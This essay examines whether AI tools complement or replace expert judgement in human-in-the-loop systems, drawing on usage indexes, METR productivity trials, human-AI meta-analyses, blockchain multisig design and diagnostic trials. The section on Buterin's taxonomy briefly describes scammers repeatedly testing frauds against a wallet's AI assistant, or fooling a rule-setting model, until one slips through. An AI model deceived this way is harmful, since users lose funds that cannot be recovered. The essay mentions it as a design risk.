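# Human-in-the-loop design for AI and blockchain systems: can tools complement expert judgement rather than replace it?

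## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Human-in-the-loop design means building automated systems that cannot act until a person approves or decides. The idea has roots in aviation and weapons control, and it now shapes much of the work people do with artificial intelligence. For example, a radiologist confirms what a program has marked on a scan, and a programmer accepts or rejects generated code. Blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, have a similar arrangement, since an ordinary payment goes out only when the account holder signs it.

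Human-in-the-loop designs are often accompanied by the claim that people most easily adopt AI tools that make them more productive, and that these tools cannot replace expert judgement. Accountants, doctors, surveyors and security auditors all publish versions of this claim. George Siosi Samuels, managing director of Faiā, wrote one about AI and blockchains together for the trade outlet CoinGeek, concluding that "it is the human who will decide". He offers no evidence for this, as is common in articles that make the claim.

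### Two claims in one

The claim is partly about adoption and partly about ability, and either part could be true without the other. Hospitals might buy assistants before autonomous readers because doctors have a say in the buying, even if the autonomous readers were more accurate. Firms might also replace experts with cheap machines even if no machine could match the experts. Sales figures for assistants are therefore weak evidence of whether the people using them are still needed.

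Tools can also complement expert judgement at first and replace it later. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, almost all respondents agreed that a person approves the machine's work today, and many expected that person to move back into a supervisory role later. One interviewee from the energy industry wanted to build confidence in the system and then "incrementally release the human". If that happens, augmenting tools do come first, but as a trial stage before the system works with less human involvement.

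People mean different things by "cannot replace". Security auditors mostly mean that no tool can do the job *yet*. At OpenZeppelin, a firm that audits blockchain programs, Wakabayashi, Wegener and colleagues gave GPT-4 28 puzzles, each built around a security flaw. The model solved 19 of the 23 that predated its training data cutoff but failed four of the five newer ones, and they concluded that AI could not remove the need for a human auditor. Trail of Bits' *Codex (and GPT-4) can't beat humans on smart contract audits* (2023) reaches the same verdict, and says a good auditor has to combine knowledge of finance, programming languages, the internals of the machine that runs the code and the behaviour of price feeds, all against a deadline. Such verdicts become outdated as models improve, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. Kirk Baird is more careful in *AI as a Force Multiplier for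 Security Engineers*, written for the blockchain security firm Sigma Prime. He grants that AI now does serious security work, but holds that it has made strong auditors faster without replacing them, and presents this as the firm's conclusion "for today". All three firms sell audits by people, so they have an interest in the answer.

The claim that no tool could *ever* replace judgement needs an argument that would still hold if models improved. RICS, the surveyors' professional body, comes close to offering one. It argues that a surveyor's judgement must frame the work at the start, that the surveyor must take responsibility for the result at the end, and that an AI system "cannot supply that itself". But framing a task well is a skill, and models have been acquiring skills, so a better model could undermine that part of the argument. Responsibility is different because courts, clients and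 professional bodies decide who bears it, and they could refuse to let a machine bear it however capable the machine became.

The third meaning is that no tool *should* replace the expert, because someone must answer for the result. The World Medical Association holds in its *Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) that final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment must always lie with the physician. In a consultation draft, CCAB's *statement to the accountancy profession on the ethical use of artificial intelligence* (2026), Britain and Ireland's accountancy bodies likewise say that an accountant may delegate a task to an AI system but remains responsible for the outcome. CCAB's ethics group had AI tools write much of the draft, then revised it and took responsibility for the text. Claire Hookham, an associate professor at the University of the Built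 Environment, told RICS's magazine for surveyors that "accountability cannot be delegated to an algorithm".

No test score can refute this last version, since one could hold it even about a machine that never erred. It therefore gives no reason to expect that the responsible person improves the result. The WMA combines the two ideas when it calls physician judgement "both an ethical imperative and a practical necessity". Experiments can provide evidence about the practical necessity, but not about the ethical imperative.

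### In, on and out of the loop

Terms such as "in the loop" are used loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define them by asking whether the system would still produce a decision without the person. If it would not, the person is *in the loop*. If it would, but the person could have stopped or changed the outcome, the person is *on the loop*. Two neighbouring levels on a well-known scale of automation show the difference. At one level, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At the next, the human has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. The two screens might look nearly identical, but if the operator is away, the first system halts while the second goes ahead once the time runs out.

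A person is *out of the loop* when the system acts and nobody can intervene. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) gives the example of collision detection, where people react too slowly to help. One person can occupy all of these positions in a single car, confirming each lane change, occasionally overriding the route, and having no part in an emergency stop except perhaps setting its sensitivity beforehand. So it only makes sense to ask where the human is for a particular decision.

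*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the phrase more broadly, to include people who give feedback or label data. The narrow sense is better for testing the claim, because it identifies who could have prevented a given mistake.

Someone who must approve every decision is in the loop by definition, even if they click "approve" without looking. Baum and Laux deny that such a person oversees anything, and they think a well-prepared supervisor on the loop may protect people better, which has consequences for legal duties of oversight. They also ask whether the person could have reached the same judgement without the machine. A radiologist who reads the scan and considers the patient's history could have, but perhaps not an intensive-care doctor who has adopted a warning system's way of assessing risk after long use. That doctor can still override an alarm,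 but is no longer a fully independent check on it.

Two human failings recur in this literature. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong output or to miss what it failed to flag. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a tool does the work. Automation bias can affect decisions on a person's first day with a tool, whereas deskilling builds up with use and may stay hidden until the tool fails. Mitchell and colleagues trace the connection to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more the system does, the less practised the operator is when they have to step in. Their paper argues a position and reports no new experiment, but if they are right, a person in the loop may become a less reliable safeguard over time, checking the thousandth request less well than the tenth.

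### Better than the person, worse than the machine

Whether a tool "helps" depends on the comparison. *Augmentation* means a person does better with the tool than without it. *Complementarity* means the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls complementarity "synergy" and describes an experiment that shows how much it can differ from augmentation.

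Participants had to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. Out of every 100 reviews, people alone judged 55 correctly, the AI alone 73, and people who saw the AI's prediction 69. The tool augmented the participants, who judged 14 more reviews in every 100 correctly with its help. But the AI alone was the most accurate, judging four more in every 100 correctly than the people it assisted.

The bookkeeping behind this is worth having, because it applies to any case in which a person reviews a machine's answers:

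pair's score = AI's score + errors the person fixes − correct answers the person spoils

With the hotel reviews, 69 = 73 + fixed − spoiled, so people spoiled four more answers than they fixed. We can't tell from the totals whether they fixed 10 and spoiled 14, for example, or fixed none and spoiled four. The same experimenters also asked people to classify pictures of birds with an AI of the same accuracy. People alone scored 81, the AI alone 73 and the pair 90. People therefore fixed 17 more of the AI's answers than they spoiled, and this is complementarity because the pair also scored higher than people alone.

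Telling these two situations apart requires testing the AI alone, which most studies don't do. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons of people working with and without generative AI. Only 171 of them included a measurement of the AI working alone. The usual finding that professionals perform better with a tool therefore does not rule out that the tool would perform even better without them.

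Augmentation is still sometimes the right thing to measure. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation, and what matters then is how well the person does with the AI's help. Someone who believes that a human must answer for the result can accept the four lost reviews in exchange, but should be aware of the loss.

### Blockchains and the price of a wrong approval

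A blockchain is a record of transactions that many independent computers keep in common. No bank or company runs it alone, so a customer who pays the wrong party cannot ask one to reverse the payment. Reversing it requires either the recipient's consent or an agreement among the network's participants to adopt a changed record, and participants have very rarely agreed to do so.

An account holder controls the account with a *private key*, a long secret number used to sign transactions. The network accepts any valid signature, even if someone else made it or the signer misunderstood the transaction. A *smart contract* is a program stored on a blockchain that holds and moves assets by its own rules. It executes those rules even if they are flawed, which is why Baird writes that missing a single critical bug can mean failure. A *DAO*, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a body whose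 members decide by votes recorded on a blockchain, often in proportion to the tokens they hold.

Large cryptocurrency holders usually use a *multisig wallet*, an account that needs signatures from several key holders before it pays out. This puts several people in the loop, but the protection depends on how independently they check each payment. Suppose a payment needs three signatures and each signer would miss a fraud one time in ten. If their checks are independent, all three will miss it one time in a thousand, but if they all rely on the same misleading screen, the second and third signatures may add almost no protection.

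A mistaken approval costs more when the payment cannot be reversed. Suppose a finance officer approves 1,000 payments of $10,000 each and gets two wrong. If a bank can recover 90% of the misdirected money, the firm loses $2,000. On a blockchain with no recovery, it loses $20,000, and the officer would have to make a tenth as many mistakes to bring the loss back to $2,000. In general, the expected loss on a payment is the probability of a wrong approval, times the amount, times the share that cannot be recovered. Banks can keep that share small, which limits the losses from inattentive approvals.

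It also weakens the person on the loop, since a switch is useful only while there is still something to stop. Mitchell and colleagues make a related argument about AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as running code or making payments, rather than only giving answers. Because an agent's mistakes can be damaging or irreversible, they want people to supervise it as it works, not only review its output.

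### Four places for AI in a blockchain "game"

In his essay *The promise and challenges of crypto + AI applications* (2024), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin classified the ways to combine AI and blockchains. He treated a blockchain application as a game, in which participants with something at stake act under fixed rules, and sorted the combinations by the AI's role in the game.

AI can be a *player* in a blockchain system, such as a bot that trades or bets in a prediction market. It can be the *interface* a person uses, such as a wallet assistant that explains what a transaction will do and warns of scams. It can supply the *rules*, as when a smart contract uses a model to settle a dispute. Or it can be the *objective*, when people use the blockchain to build and govern an AI they want for other purposes.

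Buterin thought the first of these was the easiest to get right, because the mechanism stays roughly the same and only the participants change. A bot that bets badly in a prediction market loses its stake, and the market's design doesn't assume that every participant is wise. He thought the interface role was promising but also dangerous, because if a wallet's assistant is open to everyone, scammers can test frauds on their own copy until one gets past it. An AI that makes the rules worried him more, for a similar reason: whoever learns to fool the model can take whatever the rules protect. In 2025 he returned to the governance problem with a proposal that leaves the final decision to human juries.

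Buterin's ordering does not fit the popular claim especially well. The bot-player does the trader's job, inside rules that people wrote, rather than augmenting a trader. The wallet assistant is the augmenting tool of the four, and he rated it riskier than the bot-player. The uses that are "easiest to get right" are not necessarily those "first adopted", but on his account AI is safe where the surrounding rules limit the damage from its mistakes, whether or not a person approves each move.

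### What the person might be adding

The optimistic answer is that people add judgement. They have information the machine lacks, notice unusual cases, and overrule the machine mostly when it is wrong. In the bookkeeping above, they correct more errors than they introduce, as they did with the birds.

Others reply that people add errors. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists several ways this happens: people accept a bad recommendation because it looks authoritative, reject a good one because they don't understand it, intervene where the AI already does better, fail to intervene when it faces something unfamiliar, and pay less attention after a long run of correct outputs. On this view, the hotel reviews are typical, and such cases will become more common as models improve.

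The least flattering explanation for keeping people in the loop is that they are there only to take the blame. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) warn against "carelessly placing a human in the loop", a trap policymakers fall into when they add a person to a decision because they are worried about something an algorithm cannot do. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds that the failures of such arrangements are often outside that person's control, and cautions against "scapegoating". If this explanation is right, removing the person would change who is liable but have little effect on outcomes. Evidence for it would be a series of decisions in which the person almost never refused approval, or had no way to see a reason to refuse.

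## Which AI tools people adopt, and what they hand over

The largest public record of how people divide work with an AI model is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports that Anthropic has published since early 2025 on the use of Claude, the model it sells. Software samples conversations with Claude, matches them to the tasks of known occupations and labels how the user and the model shared the work.

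A conversation counts as *automation* when the user hands Claude a task and adds little or nothing afterwards. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic lists two such patterns: a plain instruction, such as "translate this document", and a feedback loop, such as asking for an edited email and then for a more casual version. The other patterns count as *augmentation*, including asking for an explanation, developing a draft together or having Claude check the user's own work.

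The Index records how a conversation unfolds but doesn't measure what the user would have produced alone, so it can't show whether a person does better with a tool than without it. "Delegated" and "collaborative" are safer names for its two classes. The distinction between them is slight, since two requests for a warmer tone in an email make a feedback loop, while a longer exchange over the same email might count as collaboration.

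### A split that barely moved, and a channel where it did

In the first edition, from 2025, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues classed 57% of more than four million conversations as collaborative and 43% as delegated. By the September 2025 edition, delegated use had reached about half of the conversations on Claude.ai, the chat service, and had overtaken collaborative use. Anthropic found collaboration ahead again in data from November 2025, with 45% of interactions delegated, and found a further slight rise in collaboration in the March 2026 edition, which covered a week in February. The chat figures therefore show no steady move towards automation, even though the models improved a great deal over this period.

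The pattern is quite different among businesses that call the model from their own software, and Anthropic reported in September 2025 that 77% of this use was delegated. Part of the gap comes from how the model is accessed. If an insurer's program sends every incoming letter to Claude for a summary, nobody replies to Claude, so the exchange counts as delegated even if a claims handler later reads each summary carefully. Conversely, a chat may not count as delegated because the user went back and forth ten times, even if they then paste in the result unread. The classification doesn't show whether people check the results, so it can't fully support the headline that the trade outlet PYMNTS gave the January 2026 figures, *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*.

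The chat series may also be losing its most delegated work. The Decoder reported that in the March 2026 edition, coding was moving from chat to the business channel, where Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, made up a growing share. Anthropic rated Claude Code sessions 0.37 points higher than sessions in chat and Cowork, its agent for office work, on a five-point scale of how much Claude decided for itself. It attributed about two thirds of the difference to people delegating more of the same task. For example, the median blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork but one human prompt in Claude Code. Better models explain only part of the difference. A gap of 0.26 points remained among sessions that all used the mid-sized model Sonnet, so the product people use seems to matter more than the model.

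### Why assistants come first

An employee can start using an AI assistant by opening a chat window, whereas a system that replaces a step in the work needs access to the firm's records, rules for unusual cases and someone to call when it breaks. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), researchers interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude, who said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around the model. If they are right, assistants spread first because they require no reorganisation, and the larger gains come later.

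People who use an AI assistant can also check its output. A lawyer who asks for a draft letter can catch a wrong clause before sending it, so the vendor doesn't have to prove that the tool is reliable enough to run alone. The lawyer also remains liable for the letter, so insurers, regulators and clients don't have to make new decisions about liability.

These are good reasons to expect assistants first, but none of them depends on the expert being better than the machine.

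The counterargument is that keeping a person in the loop limits output. Anthropic's workforce is an extreme example. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked, and that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), reporting on the study in *Fortune*, highlighted its finding that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person.

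This matters to an employer because removing the waits can save more time than speeding up the model. If an agent spends 80 minutes of a 100-minute session waiting for its user, a model that works twice as fast shortens the session to 90 minutes, while removing the waits shortens it to 20. As models get faster, the user accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay, so the case for removing them grows even if their judgement is as good as ever. The 80% somewhat overstates the problem, because an agent that waits while its user sleeps or attends to five others is not necessarily holding up anyone's work.

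Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same limit in data on 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms. Coding assistants and agents both made programmers more productive, but the gains did not fully carry over to finished software. With agents, the obstacle was code review, in which a colleague reads a change before it is added to the software. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

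Reviewers were sending more work back than before, so a firm that dropped them to gain speed would presumably ship some of the faults they now catch. This counts against the simple version of the scaling argument, which treats reviewers only as a delay. Whether the extra speed is worth it depends on how much harm those faults would do, which will differ between an internal dashboard and a payment system.

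Full automation also has to produce acceptable work, but on whole projects it mostly does not yet. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how often judges rated an AI agent's work on a project at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent's share was 2.5% when the benchmark came out and 15.8% less than eight months later, when the best agent was Claude Fable 5. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried newer models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none of the six met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. A firm can remove the person altogether for only a minority of such projects, though that minority is growing fast.

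### Nineteen per cent slower, and sure of the opposite

All of this assumes that people adopt a tool because it makes them more productive. A randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, gives reason to doubt that people can tell whether a tool makes them more productive.

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who maintain large public software projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing, which averaged about two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude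 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour and recorded their screens.

The measure was the change in average completion time:

change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The programmers forecast that AI would reduce the time their jobs took by 24%. METR also asked economists, who forecast a 39% reduction, and machine-learning experts, who forecast 38%. Over 246 jobs, AI increased the time taken by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had reduced it by 20%.

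Screen recordings suggest that, with AI allowed, programmers spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time writing prompts, waiting, and reading the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to the code it wrote. Being able to check the output makes an assistant safe to adopt, but in this setting the checking took time. The slowdown was worse on jobs the programmers knew well, and they complained that the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up about their projects. The trial therefore supports the idea that experts had knowledge that the models of early 2025 lacked.

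It is stronger evidence against the adoption half of the claim. Many of the programmers kept using Cursor, and some said that working with AI took less effort even when it took longer. People may adopt the tools that make work feel easier and mistake that ease for speed. Sixteen people is a small sample, and Becker and colleagues warn against assuming the slowdown applies to new projects or unfamiliar code. The gap between the programmers' believed and measured speed is harder to dismiss, because they were experienced and judged their own work right after doing it.

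### What METR has measured since

The 19% slowdown is no longer a fair description of AI coding tools. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, it estimated that AI reduced completion times by 18% for the returning group (interval −38% to +9%) and by 4% for the newcomers (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include no effect, and METR calls the data unreliable because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, between 30% and 50% held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Lower pay, now $50 an hour, probably made this worse. Since the missing tasks were the ones where people expected AI to help most, METR thinks the true gain is larger than its figures.

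The refusals are evidence of a strong preference, but they don't prove that the tools work. The first group had a preference too, and it was based on a mistake about speed.

Other methods also have problems. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff, who know how wrong such estimates have been, gave the lowest answers of any group. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024, and inferred that a researcher's total output there had more than doubled. Colleagues at METR disagree with him. His inference assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and the rising revision rates reported by Chen and Stratton cast some doubt on that. METR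 also assessed Anthropic from inside, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative.

The newest experiment compares two AI models, with no unaided group. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours of active work, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is a large gain from a single change of model, but the experiment doesn't show how either group would have done without AI, or how either model would have done without a person.

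### When the ideas come from the machine

An AI assistant could supply the ideas while the expert does the routine work, the reverse of how people usually picture it. For example, three computer scientists might publish a faster way to find a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that joins every point of a network, such as the least cable needed to connect a group of towns.

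Suppose too that an AI model supplied the main ideas for the proof that the method works, and the three only checked, simplified and clarified the argument.

The Index's labels would not capture this. If the three worked through the proof with the model over many rounds, their sessions would count as collaborative, and if they sent one prompt and checked the answer offline, as delegated. In both cases they would have handed over the part of research that mathematicians tend to prize most. They would still need expertise to verify the proof, but verification is a narrower job than "expert judgement" usually suggests. It is also unusually manageable in mathematics, because a reader can check a proof step by step. A doctor who receives a treatment plan from a machine has no comparable way to check it.

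### What records of use can say about judgement

Records of use show what people are willing to hand over, and something of what employers want to keep. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers at Anthropic increasingly stress autonomy and judgement over technical knowledge, while junior staff fell from 21% to 14% of its technical departments. This is some evidence that employers still value judgement, since Anthropic uses AI about as heavily as any company. But it is only one company, with its own product to promote, and the judgement it pays for may be mostly in deciding what the agents should work on, and much less in correcting what they produce.

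Users' own survey answers are weaker evidence. Anthropic linked answers from about 9,700 Claude users to their sessions. When asked what AI would never be able to do, they most often named judgement and an understanding of context. People with at least 15 years' experience also gave lower estimates of the share of their work that AI could do, by about ten percentage points compared with beginners. Perhaps experience teaches things a model cannot learn, as the programmers in METR's study said of their own projects. But those programmers misjudged AI's effect on their speed by 39 percentage points, so long experience does not make people's assessments of AI reliable. The survey also covered only Claude users, about 30% of whom worked in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers.

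The evidence on higher-paid work is similarly ambiguous. Conversations about it have about one and a half times as many turns, and Anthropic interprets the user's continued involvement as a sign that AI is supporting these workers more than displacing them. But a log of the conversation would look much the same whether experts were improving the answer, spoiling a good one, or repairing a bad one more slowly than they could have written it themselves.

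## 106 experiments comparing people, AI and the two together

To find out whether a person improves an AI's answers, researchers need to score the person, the AI and the pair on the same task. For their 2024 meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, Vaccaro and colleagues collected original experiments that reported all three scores. They searched three research databases for work published between January 2020 and June 2023, and excluded simulations, opinion pieces and experiments that gave too little detail to calculate how much participants' results varied. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These described 106 experiments, which supplied 370 comparisons because many tested several versions of a tool or measured success in several ways.

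The evidence is now dated because the studies end in June 2023 and most used older AI that picks a label or predicts a number, rather than generative AI. In 65 of the comparisons, the researchers simulated the AI instead of using a working system.

### Ahead of people, behind the better partner

Some experiments counted correct labels and others timed the work, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to an effect size called Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores, divided by the typical distance of a participant's score from the average. If test scores average 60 and typically lie about 10 points from that average, a tool that raises the average to 65 has an effect size of 0.5. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

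People with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted participant did better than about three quarters of the unassisted ones. But the pairs scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than whichever partner was better alone (−0.39 to −0.07). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, they would be about six points ahead of people alone and two points behind the better partner. The experiments therefore usually showed augmentation but not complementarity.

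Pairs that did worse than the better partner did not necessarily do worse than the AI, because the better partner was the person in 121 of the 370 comparisons. Across all comparisons, the pairs scored 0.30 higher than the AI alone, although the interval (−0.03 to 0.62) includes zero. The better partner is also a demanding standard, because the researchers could pick it after seeing the scores, while an employer has to choose beforehand. The gain over people alone may be overestimated, since Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies in which AI helps people. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better partner.

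Results varied widely between experiments, and the type of task explained some of the variation. On decision tasks, where participants chose among options or gave a number, pairs scored 0.27 below the better partner (−0.44 to −0.10). On creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they scored 0.19 above it (−0.09 to 0.48). Only 34 comparisons involved creation, too few to establish a gain, but the difference between the two types was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then picked the final answer.

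Which partner was better alone mattered even more. When the person was better, the pair outperformed both partners by 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66). When the AI was better, the pair scored 0.54 below the AI alone (−0.71 to −0.37), although AI help raised people's own scores more in these cases (0.74) than when the person was the better partner (0.40). This is a problem for the claim that tools complement experts, because as models improve, the AI alone will outperform people on more tasks.

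The hotel reviews and bird pictures described earlier illustrate the split. Ángel Alexander Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong ran both tests with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People alone were worse than the AI at judging reviews, and the pair also did worse than the AI alone. People alone were better than the AI at recognising birds, and the pair did better than either. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that this happens because people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine. That is plausible, since someone who can't tell a fake review from a real one has little to go on when deciding whether the AI has made a mistake.

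### When a reviewer helps

How good a reviewer has to be depends on how good the AI is. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *p* the chance that the final answer is right when the AI is right, and *q* the chance that it is right when the AI is wrong. The pair's score is then

ap + (1 − a)q

and the pair beats the AI if this is greater than *a*. Subtracting *ap* from both sides gives

(1 − a)q > a(1 − p)

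which means that the reviewer repairs more answers than they spoil. Rearranging once more separates the reviewer from the machine:

q / (1 − p) > a / (1 − a)

The left side is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, divided by the share of its right answers that the reviewer makes wrong. The right side is the number of right answers the AI gives for every wrong one.

If an AI is right 80% of the time, it gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones out of 100. A reviewer who wrongly changes 10% of the right answers loses eight, so they must correct more than eight of the 20 wrong ones, or over 40%, to improve overall accuracy. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the same reviewer loses nine or ten right answers and has only five wrong ones to correct, so even correcting all five would leave the results less accurate than the AI's alone. At this accuracy, a reviewer who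 corrects half of the errors must wrongly change fewer than 3% of the right answers to improve on the AI.

In the hotel-review test, the AI gave 2.7 right answers for every wrong one. If participants changed 10% of its right answers to wrong ones, they had to correct more than 27% of its wrong answers to beat the AI alone. Under that assumption, their score of 69% implies that they corrected about 12%. In the bird test, the score of 90% means that people corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, even if they changed none of its right answers.

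The inequality doesn't prove that people become useless as AI improves, because *p* and *q* can change too. People who know that a system is usually right may overrule it less often, which raises *p*. But the remaining errors may be harder to spot, which lowers *q*. A reviewer who always agrees has *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, so the pair scores the same as the AI alone but also takes up the reviewer's time.

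It also treats all errors as equally bad. One of the paper's referees, whose comments on an early draft appear in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, objected that people supervise AI in high-stakes work because they fear rare disasters, which average accuracy does not capture. Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point and recommended measures that weight errors by the harm they do. If an AI is right in 950 cases out of 1,000, and a reviewer makes 38 of those wrong and corrects 25 of the 50 errors, accuracy falls. The reviewer is still worth having if the average corrected error would have done more than about one and a half times as much harm as the average error introduced. This is a reasonable defence of human review, but it needs evidence that reviewers catch the most harmful errors, and many of the pooled experiments measured only overall accuracy.

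Another solution is to have the person review only some of the cases. An AI that is right 95% of the time overall may be right only 60% of the time on its hardest cases. On those it gives 1.5 right answers for every wrong one, so a reviewer needs far less skill to help. In one of the pooled experiments, Hemmer and colleagues trained a model to classify images and to estimate how well a person would do on each. The model kept the images where its confidence was higher than its estimate for the person, and passed on the rest. People alone scored 67%, the AI alone 75% and the combination 84%. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work in advance like this. Their average gain over the better of the person or the AI alone was 0.22, with an interval (−0.42 to 0.87) too wide to support a conclusion.

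### The same question with newer models

In the old pool, results improved with the year of publication, from 0.56 below the better partner in 2020 to 0.11 above it in 2023. From that trend, one might have expected complementarity to be common by now.

In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments with generative AI, nearly all of them new. People working with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone (0.45 to 0.61), but 0.35 lower than whichever of the two did better alone (0.18 to 0.52). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This fits the argument for dividing the work, but those experiments may have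 differed in other ways too.

Trials of doctors using language models are a harder test of the claim, because the participants are experts working in their own field. In four of these trials, we can compare the scores of doctors without the model, the model alone, and doctors using the model.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes in detail a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues. Fifty doctors worked through complex written cases with their usual reference sources, and half of them also had GPT-4. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2026 trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 70 clinicians used a system that assessed the case itself, then wrote a synthesis of its opinion and the clinician's, pointing out where they disagreed. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*,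 gave difficult kidney cases to 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, and showed some of them GPT-5's suggestions after they had answered. They counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the participant's top three. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors working in dermatology 16 questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an answer and its sources from CORA, a system built on the open-weight model Llama-4 Scout, and could change their own answers.

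| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, in *Augmentation or erosion?* | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on who went first | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The trials used different cases and scoring, so only comparisons within a row mean much. In every row, doctors scored higher with AI than without it, and the AI alone scored higher still. However, the doctors' two-point gain with GPT-4 could easily be chance, and in *From Tool to Teammate* the AI's lead over the assisted clinicians was not statistically significant. Better models are now available than any of those tested, so the AI-alone column probably underestimates what a current model would score on the same cases.

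Chanda and colleagues' counts from the dermatology trial also give real values for the inequality. CORA was right in 644 of 736 decisions and wrong in 92, or seven right answers for every wrong one. The doctors ended up with the right answer in 577 of the 644 cases and in 31 of the 92. They spoiled 10.4% of CORA's right answers and repaired 33.7% of its wrong ones. The repair rate was 3.2 times the spoiling rate, but it had to be more than 7 times as high for the doctors using CORA to beat CORA alone.

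Doctors rarely spoiled a result by abandoning a correct diagnosis. In 61 of the 67 cases where CORA was right and the doctor's final answer was wrong, the doctor had started with a wrong answer and kept it. Bentegeac and colleagues saw the same behaviour. GPT-5 had the right diagnosis in 178 cases that doctors had first got wrong, and the doctors corrected only 85 of them. Of the 69 initially correct answers, just one became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. These specialists showed little automation bias and lost accuracy mainly by trusting the AI too little.

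Goh and colleagues suggested something like this in 2024, when they wrote that doctors might be anchored to their first impression or might be writing poor prompts. Their trial tested neither idea. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* coded doctors' chat logs from two trials and found that those who pasted in the whole case scored no better than those who typed short queries, which gives some reason to doubt the explanation about prompts. With CORA and GPT-5, the doctors didn't have to write prompts at all, and they still left many correct suggestions unused.

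Doctors were easier to mislead when they thought a cited source supported the AI's answer. Chanda and colleagues looked at the 48 decisions in which the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the cited passages supported CORA's answer, but in only eight of the 23 where at least one passage seemed to support it. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Even so, the result is worrying for designers who hope that citations will help people catch mistakes, since conscientious reviewers are supposed to check sources.

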